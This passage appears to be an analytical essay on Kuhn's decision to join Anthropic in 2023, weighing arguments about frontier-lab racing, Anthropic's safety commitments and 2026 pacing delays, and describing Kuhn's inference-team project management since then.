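Carlsmith is frank about the case against working at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will otherwise do it first. He worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent and that salaries, shares and colleagues can distort judgement. Like Kuhn, he also worries that outsiders will read too much approval into his choice. One reader replied that the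 post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That goes too far, but the case for working there does depend heavily on the belief that others would race regardless.

Karnofsky, who had also joined Anthropic by then, defended that belief in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He rejected the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone. If some developers have no wish to slow down, he argued, a careful company that drops out mainly improves their position. He believed that humanity was handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, but that the odds of a good outcome were still roughly even. He also believed that Anthropic was managing to walk a "thin line" between racing and safety.

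Events in 2026 gave some support to the description he rejects. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to help develop ways for the companies to slow down together. Employees do not set company policy, but when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Expressing support was easy, so Karnofsky may still be right about what they would do.

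Other safety researchers were leaving, including Joe Benton, who moved from Anthropic's safety team to the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. Many of his former colleagues felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. The first concern is the replaceability argument again, which Kuhn's essay gives some reason to doubt.

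Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, is the most prominent advocate of leaving frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) draws partly on his own experience of playing down warnings about AI for years because he needed to believe that his life's work was harmless. He asks employees to consider whether they want to take part in work that may be bringing humanity closer to catastrophe. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

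Bengio has an interest too, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. But his offer weakens one argument for joining a lab, because a safety-minded engineer in late 2026 could instead join a well-funded organization with no shareholders. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. LawZero did not yet exist when Kuhn was searching in early 2023.

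### The race to the top

Amodei replies to such critics that a responsible company can change how its rivals behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its good practices attract recruits, which gives other companies a reason to copy those practices. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

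Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thus accepts the worry Kuhn raised in 2023, which had since become more pressing. Karpf judged that Anthropic, which supposedly wanted to be near the front, was now winning the race.

Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, speeding up the field in 2023 prevented little useful alignment research. It would still have left governments and the public less time to prepare, and Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

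In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into better safety practices but also into a faster race to superintelligence. He doesn't think the first effect justifies the second, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall well short of what superintelligence would require. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

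Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic would give up its lead when safety required it. In 2023 it said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. The third version of its safety policy dropped its unilateral promise to slow or stop if it could not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. The list includes this change, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business, that the policy needed flexibility, and that Anthropic had made other sacrifices for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting a California AI law. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several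 of them.

The dropped promise is the stronger evidence, because the minefield strategy depends on cautious companies committing themselves in advance. In the hopeful scenario Karnofsky sketched in 2022, a company that had promised not to build dangerous systems would find it hard to break that promise. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that leaves the decision to the people who would lose the most by stopping.

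In a footnote, Carlsmith reviews several earlier episodes that raised doubts about Anthropic's governance. There is some evidence that early investors understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, and the company once had secret agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. Carlsmith thinks those agreements were bad but believes Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier was sincere, because it made sacrifices to avoid doing so. A reader of his post noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, controlled three of the five board seats, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers.

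In November 2026 Anthropic accepted two delays. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h. Anthropic described the wait as a first small step, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. Anthropic's own wait falls short of that, presumably because its rivals have not agreed to wait at all.

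## Kuhn's work and writing at Anthropic since 2023

### The inference team

Kuhn did a work trial at Anthropic in late 2022, before announcing the move, and describes it in *Impact, agency, and taste*. Kuhn was asked to write a new scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on the company's shared computers, because the existing one was making researchers' lives hard. After watching the team for a week, Kuhn suggested postponing the project because the people who ran the computers were overloaded and would have had to maintain the new scheduler as well. That suggestion drew more on management than on programming, as does most of the work Kuhn has described since.

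Kuhn was soon on the inference team. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. According to an Anthropic job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer, Inference*, the team builds and maintains the systems that serve Claude to millions of people.

Shortly after Kuhn arrived, a few colleagues proposed rewriting the team's software from scratch. Kuhn doubted the plan because of a rule of thumb that most rewrites fail and take longer than people expect, but knew too little about the code to push back hard. The rewrite took about a week and at least doubled the system's efficiency. Kuhn had come away from Wave less inclined to trust base rates over the details of a case, but had again relied on one and been wrong.

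By mid-2024 Kuhn was managing other managers. Kuhn's *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* (2024) describes two of them who had been at the company for a week and had barely got their laptops working. None of the essays gives Kuhn's job title.

The latest clear evidence that Kuhn works at Anthropic is *Impact, agency, and taste*, which refers to "my Anthropic coworkers" and came out after *How I've run major projects* (2025). No public statement was found that Kuhn has left, or that Kuhn still worked there in late 2026. Kuhn's EA Forum profile was out of date in July 2026, when it still listed Kuhn as chief technology officer of Wave.

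### Starting a training run

In *How I've run major projects*, Kuhn says he spent each of his few most productive weeks at Anthropic managing projects in crisis. His most detailed example is the start of a training run, which depended on an unnamed supplier of computing power.

When the chips for the run arrived, Anthropic tested them and found that one aspect of their performance was unexpectedly poor. Anthropic told the supplier, which assigned a large team to the problem, but the team worked on the wrong improvements because Anthropic had given it an outdated benchmark (a standard test of performance). After the mistake was discovered, the supplier switched benchmarks and changed its priorities, and Anthropic shared its own tests so that both companies could run the same code. The supplier then made improvements and Anthropic tested them, and the companies repeated this process until the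 results were good enough.

Faster programming would have helped very little. While the supplier had the wrong benchmark, the engineers would only have reached the wrong result sooner. The supplier did have to find and fix real faults, but tens of people were working on them and had trouble keeping one another informed. Those engineers then had to report each finding to their technical lead, who told Kuhn, who told another large group of engineers at Anthropic. To speed this up, Kuhn and the supplier's lead spoke at 9am and 6pm every day.

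In a hypothetical case where news comes up at random times and is held until the next call, the average wait is three and a half days with weekly calls, 12 hours with daily calls, and a little over six hours with calls at 9am and 6pm. If the problem took ten rounds to fix and news had to pass between the companies twice in each round, the total wait would be 70 days with weekly calls, ten days with daily calls, and just over five days with Kuhn's schedule. People also send messages between calls, so the real differences would be smaller.

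Kuhn picked this example to make a point about coordination, and people who coordinate for a living may be inclined to think coordination is what matters. The outdated benchmark is still good evidence that it matters, because a large team went in the wrong direction as a result, and better communication would have exposed the error earlier.

Kuhn cleared all other work for these projects and spent at least six hours a day organising them. Much of that time went on asking for updates and keeping a ranked list of the biggest open questions. He also reviewed the priorities several times a day, often without changing them. He could do this only because he understood the technical work and had the authority to make most decisions. Kuhn thinks companies usually lose out when they give an important project to a coordinator with neither technical understanding nor authority.

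Another project was the release of new software for running a model. Kuhn's team listed all the work it expected to do and saw three months before the launch that time would be very tight. That was early enough to ask for help, and another team lent someone who sped things up. But Kuhn's team had badly underestimated several tasks and was still rushing at the end. Kuhn blames inexperience, a reluctance to add enough spare time to the plan, and too few checks on whether the team was on schedule.

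Once a project has more than about ten people, Kuhn can no longer follow everything and hands parts of the management to others. He gives each of them a goal rather than a checklist, which people may complete without solving the problem. One such goal is making two implementations of a model score identically on the same tests. He finds that the best people for this role are highly organised and keep the end goal in view, "perhaps to the point of being annoying about it", and are often not the strongest engineers.

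In his guide for new project leaders, Kuhn budgets far less time for ordinary projects: under an hour for setup, then a 30-minute meeting and 15 to 30 minutes of writing each week. He also recommends stating milestones as probabilities, for example a 75% chance that a technique will work.

### Managing a company that is growing fast

Kuhn's stated hope in the 2023 post was to help with rapid growth. In the essay on trust, Kuhn explains why growth is hard even when everyone is competent. A manager who does not yet trust a colleague's judgement has to check their work, which takes up both people's time, and the distrust is often reasonable because the two have hardly worked together. If a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, only a quarter of the possible pairs of colleagues have both been there for more than a year. Kuhn once saw engineers build something they thought unnecessary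 because getting permission to drop it would have taken longer. In a debugging crisis at Anthropic, by contrast, about 25 people split the work into independent parts and trusted one another to finish them. Kuhn's remedies include giving new people trial tasks, reporting progress more often than seems necessary and admitting problems early.

In *Impact, agency, and taste*, Kuhn argues that Anthropic hires such able people that differences in technical skill matter less there than choosing what to work on and persisting until it is finished. The scarcest people are those who can take over a project so completely that others stop worrying about it, and their number limits how many things a company can do at once. Kuhn also suggests that people with an unpopular idea should announce what they intend to do and give others a chance to object, rather than wait for approval. This is sensible for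 a software rewrite, where a failure wastes a few weeks, but it would be a bad rule for releasing a dangerous model, a use Kuhn does not propose.

Kuhn's bet that the skills learned at Wave would be useful seems to have been right, though nearly all the evidence comes from Kuhn. Kuhn adapted two of the later essays, on interviewing and on managers' use of time, from documents written at Wave. Some of Wave's methods changed in the move. Kuhn recalls in *Categories of leadership on technical teams* that Wave often put people from non-technical backgrounds in charge of its teams and relied on a technical lead to help them manage the engineers. Kuhn usually advises managers to know enough to tell who is right in most technical debates. On Anthropic's inference team, the managers handle hiring, coaching and priorities, while several senior engineers lead the technical work on different parts of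 the system. When the team passed ten people, it split into "pods", each with someone to manage its projects.

### What the work does for safety

Every AI company needs to train models and serve them to customers, whatever its views on safety. When Anthropic announced Rahul Patil as its chief technology officer, it put Patil in charge of inference and said the aim was to scale Claude to meet growing demand from businesses. Kuhn's projects can therefore make AI safer mainly by helping Anthropic succeed.

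There is a reasonable case that efficient software and well-run projects help Anthropic's safety work. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips answer twice as many requests, so Anthropic can earn more or give the spare chips to its researchers, including those who study how models misbehave. A training run that starts on time gives those researchers a newer model to study. Money and strong models also give the company more influence over its rivals and governments. Kuhn says that good project management can save weeks of delay and is rarer than it needs to be, so anyone who accepts Anthropic's reasons for building powerful models should value this work highly.

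But saving those weeks also brings Anthropic's next model closer, which is the acceleration Kuhn worried about in 2023. A few well-run projects could save as much time as Anthropic gave up when it delayed pretraining in November 2026.

Defenders of the work could reply that a company ahead of schedule can spend the extra time on testing, whereas a late one will be tempted to skip it. This is plausible, but executives decide how to use the time, and the one model release that Kuhn describes had no spare time.

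Joe Carlsmith's point that people can do good work even at a harmful organisation also applies less to Kuhn than to a safety researcher, who might do such work by studying deception in models. Kuhn helps the whole company move faster, which mostly multiplies whatever effect the company has, so the value of his work depends much more on whether Anthropic is good for the world.

Success also brings growth, which can weaken a company's commitment to its mission. In a comment on the EA Forum, Kuhn wrote that growing organisations often go wrong because people do what is good for themselves but bad for the organisation, such as adjusting figures to look better or asking for staff they don't need. He thought hiring people who believe in the mission was one of the best protections. That is harder for a company that has to hire thousands of people quickly.

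No public statement was found in which Kuhn describes working directly on safety at Anthropic. Kuhn's essays mention two examples of closely related research by other people. One is the design of Claude's character, which began as a fraction of one person's time. The other is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which Chris Olah led. Kuhn may have done safety work without writing about it, and the inference team serves many other teams, some of which probably work on safety.

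### The missing verdict on Anthropic

A search of Kuhn's blog, LessWrong and the EA Forum found no statement that gives the first-principles view of Anthropic anticipated in the post or returns to the argument about AI risk. Kuhn did not promise in 2023 to publish such a view.

By August 2026 Kuhn had published eight blog posts since the one about leaving Wave. Seven are about management or getting work done. The other, about folk dancing, opens with what Kuhn calls a popular icebreaker in San Francisco, the question of how people would spend their lives if AI meant that nobody needed to work. Kuhn answers it without discussing whether AI is likely to turn out well.

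Kuhn has also left 275 comments on the EA Forum, which could include an opinion. One comment is about Anthropic, but it only discusses the company's ownership. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic, someone asked whether FTX and its sister firm might control more than half of Anthropic's votes. Kuhn thought this extremely unlikely, because companies very rarely give up that large a share in one funding round.

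In another comment, probably from late 2022, Kuhn criticized a hopeful calculation about AI risk that treated the date of human-level AI and the date of a solution to AI safety as independent. He thought they were very unlikely to be independent, but did not work out the consequences. Suppose human-level AI is expected in 20 years and a safety solution in 25, each with a standard deviation of ten years. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, safety comes first about 36% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same discoveries speed up both, the figure drops to about 21%. The correlation makes large gaps between the dates less likely, so the one expected first is more likely to come first.

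Kuhn's published writing about Anthropic's strategy since joining is about how employees learn it. In the essay on trust, Kuhn praises the hour-long talks that Dario Amodei gives roughly every two weeks, and says that almost everyone at the company is trying to build a mental "Dario simulator" to consult when Amodei is busy. This is a sensible way to keep a large company working towards the same goals. But an employee who could predict Amodei's decisions perfectly might still have no opinion on whether they were right.
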